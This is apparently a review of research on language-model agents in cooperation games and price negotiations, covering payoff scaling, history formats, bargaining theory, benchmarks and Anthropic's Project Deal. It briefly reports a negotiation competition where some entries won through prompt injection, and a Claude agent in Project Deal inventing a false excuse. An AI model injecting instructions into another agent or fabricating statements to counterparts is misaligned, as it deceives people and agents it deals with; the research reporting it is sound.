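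Alternatively, some models may read the penalties as points to collect. Then the option that the researchers count as cooperation always earns a player more points (2 instead of 0, or 10 instead of 6), yet both players do better if neither chooses it (6 each instead of 2). The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but with the two options swapped. A selfish agent would pick the option recorded as cooperation and a cooperative agent the one recorded as defection, which would produce the kind of reversal seen in the table. Huynh and colleagues suspected Claude 3.5 Haiku of a similar mistake in Vietnamese when λ was 0.1. Han and colleagues checked that their logs matched the penalties, but they did not test whether the models understood the game.

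In 2024, Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari compared how a game's structure and the story that frames it influence language models. Han and colleagues cite their work as evidence that models differ in how much each factor affects them.

Huynh and colleagues ran a three-player public goods game in which each agent either contributed 10 points or kept them, and there the personality line did work as intended. Agents told they were selfish contributed at most about 2% of the time. Among agents told they were cooperative, GPT-4o contributed far more often in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral contributed at almost the same rate in both.

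Huynh's team also varied the multiplier on contributions from 1.1 to 2.9. Unlike a change of units, this changes the incentive, because the net loss from contributing falls from 6.3 points to 0.3. All three models generally contributed more as the multiplier rose, in both languages. The averages come from only six to ten runs per condition, but they suggest that agents can respond sensibly to a real incentive even if they also respond to irrelevant details.

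### Recognising strategies

To identify the strategies behind language models' moves, Huynh and colleagues trained a small neural network on simulated games played with four known strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if the partner cooperated and switches if the partner defected. They then applied the network to games played by language models and kept only the cases where it gave one strategy a probability above 90%. The most common label was win-stay, lose-shift for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and always cooperate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.7%).

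The network has to label every game as one of these four strategies, so Han and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the earlier study, also checked whether any of the four would have made exactly the same ten moves. None would have in 95% of the games labelled tit-for-tat and 97% of those labelled win-stay, lose-shift, so these labels describe only a loose resemblance.

The same data show that the conditional rates researchers often use to identify reciprocity can mislead. All six models were more influenced by their own previous move than by their partner's. Cooperating in one round raised Qwen's chance of cooperating in the next by 75 percentage points, whereas its partner's cooperation lowered it by about 10. Suppose one pair of agents always cooperates and another always defects, regardless of what their partners do. When the two pairs are pooled, agents always cooperate after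 a partner cooperates and never after a partner defects, just as tit-for-tat players would. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing rounds in which the agent's own last move was the same but the partner's differed.

### Eight ways to record the same past

The record of earlier rounds is also part of the prompt. Goodyear and colleagues tested eight versions of this record in a 40-round traffic game played by 18 copies of GPT-4o. In Game A, drivers choose between two roads, and each loses 210 plus 10 for every driver on the same road. In equilibrium, nine drivers take each road and everyone loses 300.

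Game B adds a link that lets drivers use the crowded part of both roads and avoid the fixed charge of 210. Each crowded part costs a driver 10 for every driver on it, or at most 180, so taking the link saves at least 30 whatever the others do. But if all 18 drivers take it, each pays 360, and the extra road has made everyone worse off. This is called Braess's paradox. Game B is a social dilemma for 18 players, and in equilibrium they all defect by taking the link.

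The records differed in three ways:

- They listed either the agent's own choices alone or also the number of drivers on each road.
- They gave either the agent's payoff or its regret, which is how much more it would have earned on the best road, given what the others did.
- They consisted either of the whole conversation, including the agent's earlier answers, or of a short summary of each round.

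For example, if 13 drivers take the lower road in Game A and 5 take the upper, each driver on the lower road pays 340. If one of them had taken the upper road instead, she would have been the sixth driver there and paid 270, so her regret is 70.

To measure closeness to equilibrium, the researchers added up how far the number of drivers on each road was from the equilibrium number. A split of 13 and 5 gives 4 + 4 = 8. They then checked whether this distance tended to shrink over the 40 rounds, and also recorded average regret and how often each agent switched roads. The average number of drivers on the link in Game B, where the equilibrium is 18, was:

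| Content of the record | Whole conversation | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs, own choices only | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret, everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret, own choices only | 17.5 | 17.7 |

People who played the same game in an earlier laboratory experiment averaged 14.8. GPT-4o can therefore look much less strategic than people or slightly more strategic, depending on the record of play.

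In Game A the average was close to nine drivers per road under every format, but the numbers swung widely between rounds. With the whole conversation in the prompt, only about 15% of drivers were on the emptier road in a typical round, compared with about 40% with a summary and 50% in equilibrium. Drivers tended to see that one road had been crowded and then switch to the other together. Goodyear and colleagues suggest that agents with the full conversation paid too much attention to the last round, though they base this on an informal reading of a few answers. Summaries generally reduced switching in both games, as did leaving out the other drivers' choices.

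In Game B, summaries generally lowered the drivers' payoffs because they brought more drivers onto the link. Judged by average earnings, the less stable groups were more cooperative than the most stable ones, but the answers the paper describes are about avoiding congestion and do not mention sparing others.

A record of regret also inherently favours selfish play. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator's regret is one point in every round and a defector's is always zero. A cooperating agent shown its regret would therefore see after each round that defecting would have scored higher, even if its partner cooperates only because the agent does.

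### When there is more state to describe

The traffic network resets after every round, so each round adds only a few numbers to its record. A fishery prompt also has to cover the size of the stock, how fast it grows, what each boat caught and perhaps where the fish are. The experimenter must decide whether to give the stock in tonnes or as a percentage of its maximum, whether to list past levels, and whether to say what next year's stock will be if nobody fishes. Goodyear and colleagues had eight formats from three two-way choices, and adding these three would make 64.

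Some of these choices also do part of the agent's reasoning for it. In the traffic game, a program can calculate regret from a single round. In a fishery, the regret from a large catch depends on how much it reduces everyone's catch in later years, so a program that reports it has already made the forecast that the experiment is supposed to test the agent on. Reporting only this year's regret would make overfishing look harmless.

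The effects of wording can also accumulate, because overfishing in one round leaves fewer fish for later rounds. If two prompts lead to slightly different catches in the first round, the stock could eventually stay healthy under one and collapse under the other.

### Which conclusions survive

Absolute cooperation rates do not hold when the wording or payoff scale changes. Grok's cooperation in 81% of moves, for example, is a result for one payoff scale, one story and one set of languages and personality lines. A change of payoff units could also reverse a finding that models are more or less cooperative than people.

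Comparisons between models under one prompt are only slightly more reliable. Grok was the least cooperative of the six models at λ = 0.01 and the most cooperative at λ = 1,000. Yet Claude and Qwen had the two lowest overall rates at all eight scales from 0.25 upwards, so a broad ranking can hold over a range of ordinary payoffs. Han and colleagues attributed 45% of the variation in average cooperation among their five main models to differences between the models, and another 35% to differences in how the models responded to language and scale. Anyone who wants the more cooperative of two models should therefore test both in the setting where they plan to use it.

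A finding about the effect of a rule change is more reliable if the effect is large and appears in several models and games. CoopEval's findings on contracts and mediators meet this standard, though CoopEval wrote the payoffs in only one way. A single comparison is not enough, because the effect of the personality line reversed in Claude and Gemini 3.5 when only the units changed.

These effects weaken claims about disposition most. If a model cooperated because it valued the other player's welfare, a switch from dollars to cents should not make it defect. Every agent in the scaling study was also told that it was cooperative or selfish, so even the study's averages are weak evidence of how the models behave by default.

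Grok's drop at λ = 100 involved penalties of 200, 600 and 1,000, which are ordinary sums in a commercial negotiation. It is fair, though, to discount the most extreme results, because real users probably rarely quote sums like 0.02 and much of the change occurred at λ = 1 or below.

### Controls for a sound study

Before each model plays, the researchers should ask it which outcome is best for it and which is best for the pair, to check whether it has mistaken penalties for rewards. They should also swap the labels and the order of the options. Cooperation was always Option B in the scaling study, so a model that preferred that letter would have seemed more cooperative than it was. Goodyear and colleagues renamed the points on their map to avoid this problem.

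A study should repeat its main comparison with several wordings, at least two payoff scales and more than one format for the record. Changing the scale also gives a baseline for judging other effects. If rewriting dollars as cents moves cooperation by ten percentage points, an effect of five percentage points from a new rule is weak evidence that the rule matters. Versions without a personality line, and without an instruction to maximise one's own points, would show how much of the behaviour comes from the prompt. Han and colleagues also propose a version without numbers that only ranks the outcomes from best to worst.

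Researchers should report results separately for each model and language, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. They should also report how many answers they could not read and how they counted them, because Han and colleagues counted such answers as defections and kept full records of them for only one model. None of this need be expensive for short games, since Han and colleagues' whole study, including pilot and failed runs, cost less than 160 US dollars.

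## Simulated price negotiations between models

In a simulated negotiation, researchers set both sides' reservation prices, so they know in advance whether a deal is possible and what it would be worth. Besides the deal rate and the price, they record how long the agents take, since waiting is often costly, and whether either agent accepts a loss. In the earlier example, where the seller's limit was 60 and the buyer's was 100, a sale at 105 would be worse for the buyer than no sale, so a buyer's agent that agreed to it would fail its user even if it seemed cooperative.

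### How patience divides the surplus

If neither side minds waiting, any price from 60 to 100 can be an equilibrium. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that a single price emerges once delay makes a deal worth less to both sides. In his model, the two sides take turns making offers and know each other's limits. Each rejection multiplies the value of a later gain by a discount factor, δ.

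Suppose both players have a δ of 0.9 and the seller makes the first offer. Let x be the part of the surplus that the player making an offer can expect to keep. If the buyer rejects, he makes the next offer and can expect x himself, which is worth 0.9x to him now. The seller must therefore leave him 0.9x and has no reason to leave him more:

x + 0.9x = 40, so x = 40 / 1.9 ≈ 21.05.

She asks for about 81.05, and he accepts at once and gains 18.95. If the players differ in patience, the price when the seller opens is

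p = c + (v − c)(1 − δ_b) / (1 − δ_s δ_b),

where c and v are the seller's and buyer's limits and δ_s and δ_b their discount factors. Going first is worth only about two points here, but patience is worth far more. If the buyer's δ falls to 0.4 and the seller's stays at 0.9, the seller gets 37.5 of the 40 points. If the seller is the impatient one, she gets 6.25.

### Why some impasses are rational

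Real buyers and sellers seldom know each other's limits, so some worthwhile deals fail even when both sides bargain well. Suppose a seller who will accept no less than 60 can name only one price, and thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be 100 or 70. If she asks for 69, the buyer accepts in either case and she gains 9. If she asks for 99, the buyer accepts only if his limit is 100, so she gains 39 half the time, or 19.5 on average. She therefore asks for 99, and if the buyer's limit is 70, the deal fails and they lose a surplus of 10.

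Fixing the price at 65 would solve this example, because both kinds of buyer would accept. But in 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no rule can solve the problem in general. Their theorem applies when each side's limit is private and drawn independently from a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap, so nobody knows in advance whether a surplus exists. If both sides can walk away and nobody subsidises the trade, self-interested players will sometimes miss a worthwhile deal under any rule. This happens because each side gains by exaggerating, and the surplus is not always large enough to reward both for being honest.

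For example, if each limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the best possible procedure leads to a deal only when the buyer's limit is at least 25 above the seller's. The players miss about 44% of worthwhile deals but still realise 84% of the total surplus, because the missed deals are the least valuable ones. An occasional impasse is therefore poor evidence that an agent cannot cooperate. If agents close almost every possible deal, at least one side is probably giving up more than a purely self-interested player would.

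In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain over an item without knowing each other's price limits. They set each limit at one of ten values from $1,000 to $1,900 and ran every combination ten times. When the buyer's limit was above the seller's, the agents closed 91.8% of the deals and realised 92.7% of the surplus, which is the gap between the two limits. The price differed from the midpoint of the limits by an average of 8.7% of the surplus, or about 3.5 points if the buyer's limit is 100 and the seller's is 60.

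Deng and colleagues compare this with a theoretical ceiling of about 74%, but that figure is for the least favourable distribution of limits. Their evenly spaced limits are closer to the example with the 84% ceiling, which the agents still exceeded. One of their sample conversations suggests how. The seller, whose limit is $1,000, turns down $1,050, and the buyer eventually pays their full limit of $1,100 and gains nothing. A seller who expected this from every buyer could hold out. The agents also made deals in about 5% of the cases where the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so one of them must have accepted a loss, even though the agents were repeatedly told in the prompt that the limits were absolute.

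In a second experiment, each agent knew the other's price limit as well as its own, as in Rubinstein's model. The seller made the first offer and received about 63% of the surplus when the prompts told both agents to be patient, and 78% when they told both to close quickly. These shares imply discount factors of 0.59 and 0.28, and they stayed roughly constant once the surplus was large, as Rubinstein's model predicts. However, the agents may not have taken delay into account at all, since a habit that favours whoever offers first, such as treating the first offer as a reference point, could also produce these shares.

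### Opening offers and tone

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) built NegotiationArena, one of the first platforms for bargaining between language models. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, they used it to test GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two early versions of Claude. In the sales game, the object costs the seller 40, the buyer would pay up to 60, and the seller makes the first offer. Most pairs of models settled below the midpoint of 50. GPT-4 was the toughest buyer and paid 41 on average, which left the seller a gain of 1 out of a possible 20.

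In further games between copies of GPT-4, a higher opening price usually led to a higher final price, an effect psychologists call anchoring (the rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match). The agents also tended to split the difference between the last two offers, which rewards an extreme opening. If a buyer has offered 50, a seller who asks for 90 gets 70 at the midpoint, and one who asks for 110 gets 80. GPT-4 sometimes met in the middle even when this made no sense. When the buyer's limit was about ten times the seller's cost, the buyer answered the seller's first price with a higher one in 41% of trials.

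Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, found anchoring in the sale of a camera. Gemini 1.5 Pro paid an average of $445 when the seller opened at $550, $432 when the seller opened at $520, and $423 when it made the first offer itself. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash paid $481, $476 and $486 in the same three conditions, so it did not benefit from making the first offer.

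The agents' tone also affected the results. Bianchi and colleagues told one copy of GPT-4 to feign desperation and beg, which raised its payoff by about 20% against an ordinary copy. They told another to be cunning and insult its opponent. In a game about dividing $100, the insulting agent got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner, but it averaged about $49, almost the same as an agent without that instruction. Its negotiations failed more often, and the win rate excludes games in which both sides get nothing.

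Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, studied tone on a much larger scale. They held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and faced every other agent, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. One task was the sale of a chair. The others, a lease and a job offer, covered several issues, so the agents could create value by trading concessions.

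The researchers had GPT-4.5 rate how much each prompt emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals in every kind of task. In tasks with several issues, they also earned more points overall, though fewer per deal. Dominant agents claimed more in each deal. As a hypothetical example, an agent that reaches a deal in 95% of its negotiations and gains 18 points from each deal would average 17.1 points per negotiation, while one that reaches a deal in 75% and gains 22 would average 16.5.

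All the agents used the same model, so their results differed because of the prompts. But participants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways. Some entries succeeded through prompt injection, sending the other agent text that it mistook for instructions. Points won this way reflect a security flaw in the opponent more than bargaining skill.

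### A supply contract with private information

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, set a harder problem and compared the agents' play with an exact theoretical solution. They ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes goods for 30 each and a buyer resells them for 60. The two must agree on a quantity q and a total payment T. Average demand is either 80 or 40 units. The buyer knows which, while the seller knows only that both are equally likely. With actual demand D, their expected profits are

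buyer: 60 · E[min(D, q)] − T

seller: T − 30q,

where E[min(D, q)] is the number of units the buyer can expect to sell. T cancels when the two are added, so the payment only divides the surplus, as a price does. The quantity determines how large the surplus is. If demand follows a bell curve with the study's standard deviation of 10, the best quantities are 80 and 40, and they yield a surplus of about 2,161 and 961. The agents can therefore close a deal and still waste much of its value.

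A buyer with high demand might want to pretend that his demand is low. Suppose the seller takes a fraction s of the surplus she believes there is. An honest buyer keeps 2,161(1 − s). A buyer who pretends to have low demand orders 40 units, sells them all for 2,400 and pays 1,200 + 961s, so he keeps 1,200 − 961s. On this simple calculation, pretending leaves him better off only if s is above about 0.8, which means he is in a very weak position, for instance because he is much less patient than the seller.

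Liang and Xu's benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player chooses a best response given its beliefs about the other and updates those beliefs by the rules of probability as offers arrive. When the buyer opens, the two reach a deal in round one. When the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts immediately, and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. On average this takes 1.25 rounds.

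When each model played a copy of itself, the agents closed 98.9% of deals and realised 95.4% of the possible surplus, but they took 2.98 rounds. The researchers had given each side a discount factor of between 0.4 and 0.9. After discounting, the agents kept 66.2% of the surplus, compared with 96.4% in the equilibrium. This cost is partly notional, because a round between two programs takes seconds, and Liang and Xu treat it as a stress test. The results for each company's strongest and oldest models were:

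| Model | Rounds | Surplus realised | Buyer's share | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | 98.2% | 37.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.31 | 99.8% | 53.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.75 | 98.7% | 91.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.45 | 98.7% | 44.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.48 | 89.8% | 52.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.40 | 84.6% | 39.8% | 36.2% |

Nearly all the loss-making deals came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two of the nine models that do not reason before answering. The prompt told every agent to reject such deals. In 79% of the loss-making deals, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn from the goods. The buyer's calculation is harder because it involves uncertain demand, while the seller only has to compare the payment with its costs. These losses look like mistakes, so they are weak evidence of generosity. Every agent in the competition run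 by Vaccaro and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini, so the model's weakness with numbers may have affected those results.

The opening offers help to explain the extra rounds. Buyers who opened revealed their demand by asking for about 78 units when it was high and 42 when it was low. Sellers who opened proposed 60.5 units on average, almost exactly halfway between the best quantities for high and low demand. A contract for 60 units loses about 366 points of surplus in either case. The agents usually corrected the quantity in later rounds, so the delays had some benefit.

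Patience affected the division of the surplus in the direction that theory predicts, but less strongly. When buyers were much less patient than sellers, they received 40%, compared with about 13% in equilibrium. When sellers were much less patient, buyers received 71%, compared with 91% in equilibrium. The order of offers hardly mattered, with buyers receiving 54.1% when they made the first offer and 52.8% when they did not. Buyers with high demand sometimes pretended to have low demand, but they did so least often when they were impatient, which is when it should benefit them most.

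Liang and Xu report that the four factors they compare explain only 15% of the variation in how agents divide the surplus, and that patience accounts for 90% of that 15%. The model's developer, which is not one of the four factors, made a large difference.

When a model negotiates with itself, a one-sided split could come from a tough buyer or a soft seller, and there is no way to tell which from that result alone. The buyer got 91.4% of the surplus when Qwen3-Max played itself. In mixed pairs, Qwen3-Max got about 61% as a buyer against Gemini 3 Pro but only 27% on average as a seller against the other two flagship models, so much of its self-play result came from weak selling. Gemini 3 Pro split the surplus almost evenly with itself but did best in mixed pairs, getting 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller.

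Among OpenAI's models, the stronger GPT-5.2 got better terms than GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller. Anthropic's Project Deal, in which agents traded on behalf of the company's employees, also found that stronger models did better. This pattern did not hold across developers. Qwen3-Max, for example, did poorly as a seller.

The main patterns held when the agents could exchange only numbers, without chat. The share of deals closed fell slightly, to 96.4%, and the differences between developers remained. A firm can also choose how patient its agent should act. Even when delay cost the firm little, five of the nine models did better as buyers if the prompt described the firm as less patient than it was. In Rubinstein's bargaining model, a less patient player gets worse terms, so these agents were not using their patience well.

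### What a high deal rate can hide

Agents can agree almost every time and still overlook a much better deal. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, test this with a task that has two goods, A and B, and 100 units of each. Agent 1 gets two points for each unit of A and one for each unit of B, and Agent 2's values are the reverse. If Agent 1 takes a units of A and b units of B, their combined score is

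2a + b + (100 − a) + 2(100 − b) = 300 + a − b.

Splitting both goods evenly gives each agent 150 points, or 300 in total. If each agent takes all of the good it prefers, each gets 200 points and the total reaches its maximum of 400, so the even split yields 75% of the maximum.

The researchers tested two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, 30 times in each condition and with several versions of the values. In free conversation, the models reached a deal in 90% and 93% of trials. These deals achieved about 75% and 76% of the maximum, roughly the same as the even split. Requiring a fixed message format, as the new protocols for communication between agents allow, raised the deal rate to 100% for both models. Llama 4 Scout's deals then achieved about 83% of the maximum, but Llama 3.1's improved only slightly. The measured deal rates also depend on how software reads the conversations.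 The researchers checked Llama 3.1's three apparent failures and found that two were agreements their program had missed.

Their auction experiment has the opposite problem, because its measure makes harmless behaviour look like a failure. Three agents value an item at 40, 65 and 90, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is never worse than any other bid. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1's was exactly 90 in only one. Albayaydh and Zhao consider this their sharpest finding. But Llama 3.1's bids ranged from 75 to 100, and if the others bid their true values, any bid above 65 wins at a price of 65, so bidding inexactly cost it nothing. It could have cost it something if another agent had valued the item at close to 90.

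Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate the sale of real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer's budget ranged from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the seller's wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, the models should never make a deal, because any sale means that the buyer has overspent, the seller has sold at a loss, or both. But GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B had above-average deal rates at every budget, including the lowest.

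High deal rates did not bring high profits. As a seller, GPT-3.5 closed many sales on thin margins, and GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit. GPT-4o-mini made the largest profit per sale but closed too few sales. The choice of model mattered more for sellers than for buyers. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

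Zhu and colleagues identify several risks for users. Buyer agents may exceed their budgets or pay more than the retail price, seller agents may sell below cost, and some pairs keep negotiating without reaching a deal. Buyers with larger budgets also settled more readily, although their instructions were to get the lowest price. Part of that difference is unavoidable, since a buyer with a small budget can only buy at low prices. But a user who lets an agent spend up to 120% of the retail price presumably still wants it to pay less.

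An alternative is to combine several aspects of a negotiation in one score. Oh and colleagues do this in AgoraBench, which covers nine market settings, such as monopolies, payment in instalments and sellers who may mislead. Their measure for buyers, MERIT, is

1.01 × (v − p) / (v − c) + 0.88 × (ask − p) / (ask − c) + 1.10 × match,

where p is the price paid, "ask" is the seller's opening price, and "match" measures how similar the purchase is to what the buyer wanted. The weights come from a survey in which 180 people chose the better of two negotiations. MERIT predicted their choices better than profit alone did, with an accuracy score of 0.80 against 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

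MERIT may capture what people like in a negotiation, but it is a poor measure of what the buyer gains. In the 100/60 example, suppose the seller opens at 120 and the buyer gets exactly the object he wanted. A price of 80 scores about 2.20, while a price of 100 still scores 1.40 even though it leaves him with no gain. If the seller had opened at 160, a price of 100 would score 1.63, although the buyer would be no better off.

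Ranking models by average score gives a different order from ranking them by deals closed. Of the five older models that Oh and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo closed the most deals (88.5%), with an average score of about 1.26. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest average score, 1.38, but closed 80.3% of its deals.

### State in a negotiation

The facts that matter change during a negotiation. They include the offers already made, what each side believes about the other's limit, and how much time is left. Most of these experiments record only the final deal, which is weak evidence of how well an agent tracked those facts. The anchoring results suggest that models respond to earlier offers, but often by a simple rule such as splitting the difference. In one of AgoraBench's negotiations, GPT-4o-mini did not keep to its own offers as a buyer, going from $480 down to $475 and $450, then back up to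 $480.

*Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether a model understands the buyer. Its benchmark, BargainBench, contains 3,014 scripted dialogues based on second-hand marketplaces. After each message from the buyer, the model sees the conversation so far and picks the buyer's intentions from a list of 20. The researchers measure precision (the share of the model's picks that are right) and recall (the share of the true intentions it finds), and combine them into an F1 score, where 100% is perfect.

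Qwen2.5-72B had the highest F1, 55%, on dialogues of three turns. It scored 50% on two turns and 49% on four or more, so longer dialogues were not consistently harder. GPT-5's chat version had the highest precision, but its F1 reached only 52% on three turns. DeepSeek-V3 scored below 27%, mostly because more than half of its answers were not on the list. The models recognised questions about authenticity or terminology well but did poorly with rare or ambiguous intentions. Some of the categories overlap, so even a careful human reader might not score 100%. The test does not measure bargaining, because the model makes no offers and does not have to estimate the buyer's limit.

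Liang and Xu's supply contract requires more of an agent, which has to infer demand from an offer and then act on that inference. The sellers' opening offers of 60 units suggest that they started from the average and relied on the buyer to correct them. In equilibrium, a seller opens with terms that the two kinds of buyer will answer differently, and learns from the answer which kind it faces.

Bianchi and colleagues used the ultimatum game to test whether models reason about the time left. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. GPT-4 accepted almost any positive amount. They then added an earlier turn, so the player who opened also made the final decision. A player who wants only money should still accept anything above zero at that point, but GPT-4 rejected offers more often as they became less fair. In the standard game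 its reasoning sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game by name, so it may have been recalling the textbook answer. The models in the supply study did respond to discounting, which makes a later deal worth less. They settled in an average of 2.63 rounds when the buyer was very impatient, 3.39 when both sides were patient, and 4.02 when the prompt did not mention discounting.

A penalty for delay gives a negotiation a little of the changing state that critics of simple games ask for, since each rejection leaves the agents less to divide, much as overgrazing leaves less grass. But the loss follows a fixed formula given in the prompt, and it stops once the agents make a deal. No sale in these experiments affects the next one. A buyer who pushes a supplier down to its cost meets a new supplier the next time, whereas a real supplier might cut quality, go out of business or refuse to sell to that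 buyer again.

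## Negotiating for people and trading in markets

In most simulated negotiations, two agents bargain over goods whose value the researchers made up. An agent that trades for a real person first has to find out what that person wants. Its deals can also affect people who have no part in them, as when two sellers agree on a price that their customers then pay.

### A market in employees' belongings

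In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long market in which copies of its model Claude traded the belongings of 69 employees (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Each employee received a budget of $100 and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they would sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how to bargain. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals in the company's messaging program without consulting anyone.

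Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People handed over the goods afterwards in only one of the markets, an all-Opus one, and they learned which it was only after answering a survey about all four. The agents in that market made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. Nobody knows how many of the items had a possible buyer who would pay the seller's minimum, so these figures don't show what share of the possible deals the agents made.

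The mixed markets are good evidence of how much a stronger agent helps, because models were assigned to people at random. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so these differences are sizeable. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

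Adding the two price effects gives the expected price relative to a deal between two Haiku agents:

| | Haiku buyer | Opus buyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Haiku seller** | 0 | −$2.45 |
| **Opus seller** | +$2.68 | +$0.23 |

Upgrading one party's agent moves money to that party from the other, but upgrading both agents hardly changes the price, so the price gains come almost entirely from having a better agent than the other party. Anthropic cautions that the models also influenced which deals took place, so the estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

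Participants did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku. That split could easily be chance. But the sample is small, and at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for a statistically significant result, so some of them may have noticed. They could also compare all four sets of results, which ordinary customers could not do.

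Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Tone mattered more in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, though it included far more negotiations, which made an effect easier to detect.

Project Deal cannot show how agents would treat strangers. The participants were colleagues who would meet to exchange the goods, and their employer had promised that the exchanges would go ahead. Agents could not take payment and then fail to deliver, and there was no later market in which a bad reputation could hurt them. The stakes were low, every agent was a version of Claude, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

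The experiment did not test deception either, but one agent did make things up. While arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, it claimed to have been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing a person chatting online. A false statement about the brakes on a bike could do much more harm than a false excuse like this one.

### People, language models and a Bayesian program

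Project Deal had no group of people bargaining for themselves, so it cannot show whether agents bargain differently from their users. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with an invented game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. Players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two accept or decline. The game lasts nine turns.

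The researchers had 216 people play in groups of three for real money. They then gave the same starting positions to groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, and groups of a specially written Bayesian program. The program keeps a list of what the other players' values might be and crosses out those that conflict with what the players accept or refuse. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. The table gives the total surplus of each kind of group, as a percentage of what a planner who knew all the values could achieve:

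| Chip colours | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 60 | 69 | 42 | 74 |
| Three | 59 | 62 | 42 | 80 |
| Four | 54 | 54 | 37 | 73 |

People and GPT-4o did about equally well but traded differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and they often mentioned fairness in the survey afterwards. The language models often proposed trades that gained them almost nothing, sometimes offering five chips for one, and the other players usually accepted. The Bayesian program asked for more chips than it gave, and the other players often refused.

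Total surplus does not reveal these differences, because the terms of a trade, like a price, only divide it. Suppose a red chip is worth $0.20 to the proposer and $0.80 to a partner, and the proposer offers five red chips:

| Green chips asked in return | Proposer's gain | Partner's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| 5 | $1.50 | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| 7 | $2.50 | $0.50 | $3.00 |

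An agent that asks for two green chips instead of seven adds just as much to the total, but its user gains nothing. Qian and colleagues suggest that training on cooperative dialogue may have made the models so accommodating, though their experiment does not test this.

The Bayesian groups bargained hardest and still produced the largest total, which is further evidence that conceding is different from cooperating. A program that looks for the largest gain to itself will often find trades between players who value the chips very differently, and those trades also create the most surplus. But the program assumes that others accept any trade that benefits them, an assumption that holds for its copies but often not for people. Each group contained only one kind of player, so the results do not show how well the program, or the accommodating language models, would do against people. The players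 also could not talk, and both language models are now old.

### Shopping among many sellers

Agents in larger markets also have to find someone to trade with. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft and Arizona State University, simulates markets in which up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as restaurants, each have their own agent. A customer's agent searches the listings, sends questions, receives proposals and pays for the one it chooses. Its instructions are to meet all of the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

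A purchase's score is the customer's value for the items minus the price, but the value counts only if the business meets every requirement. The researchers set the value at twice the items' average price. If a customer wants to eat outdoors and order a dish that costs $11 on average, the value is $22. Buying the dish for $10 scores 12 at a restaurant with outdoor seating and −10 at one without. Consumer welfare is the sum of these scores over all customers.

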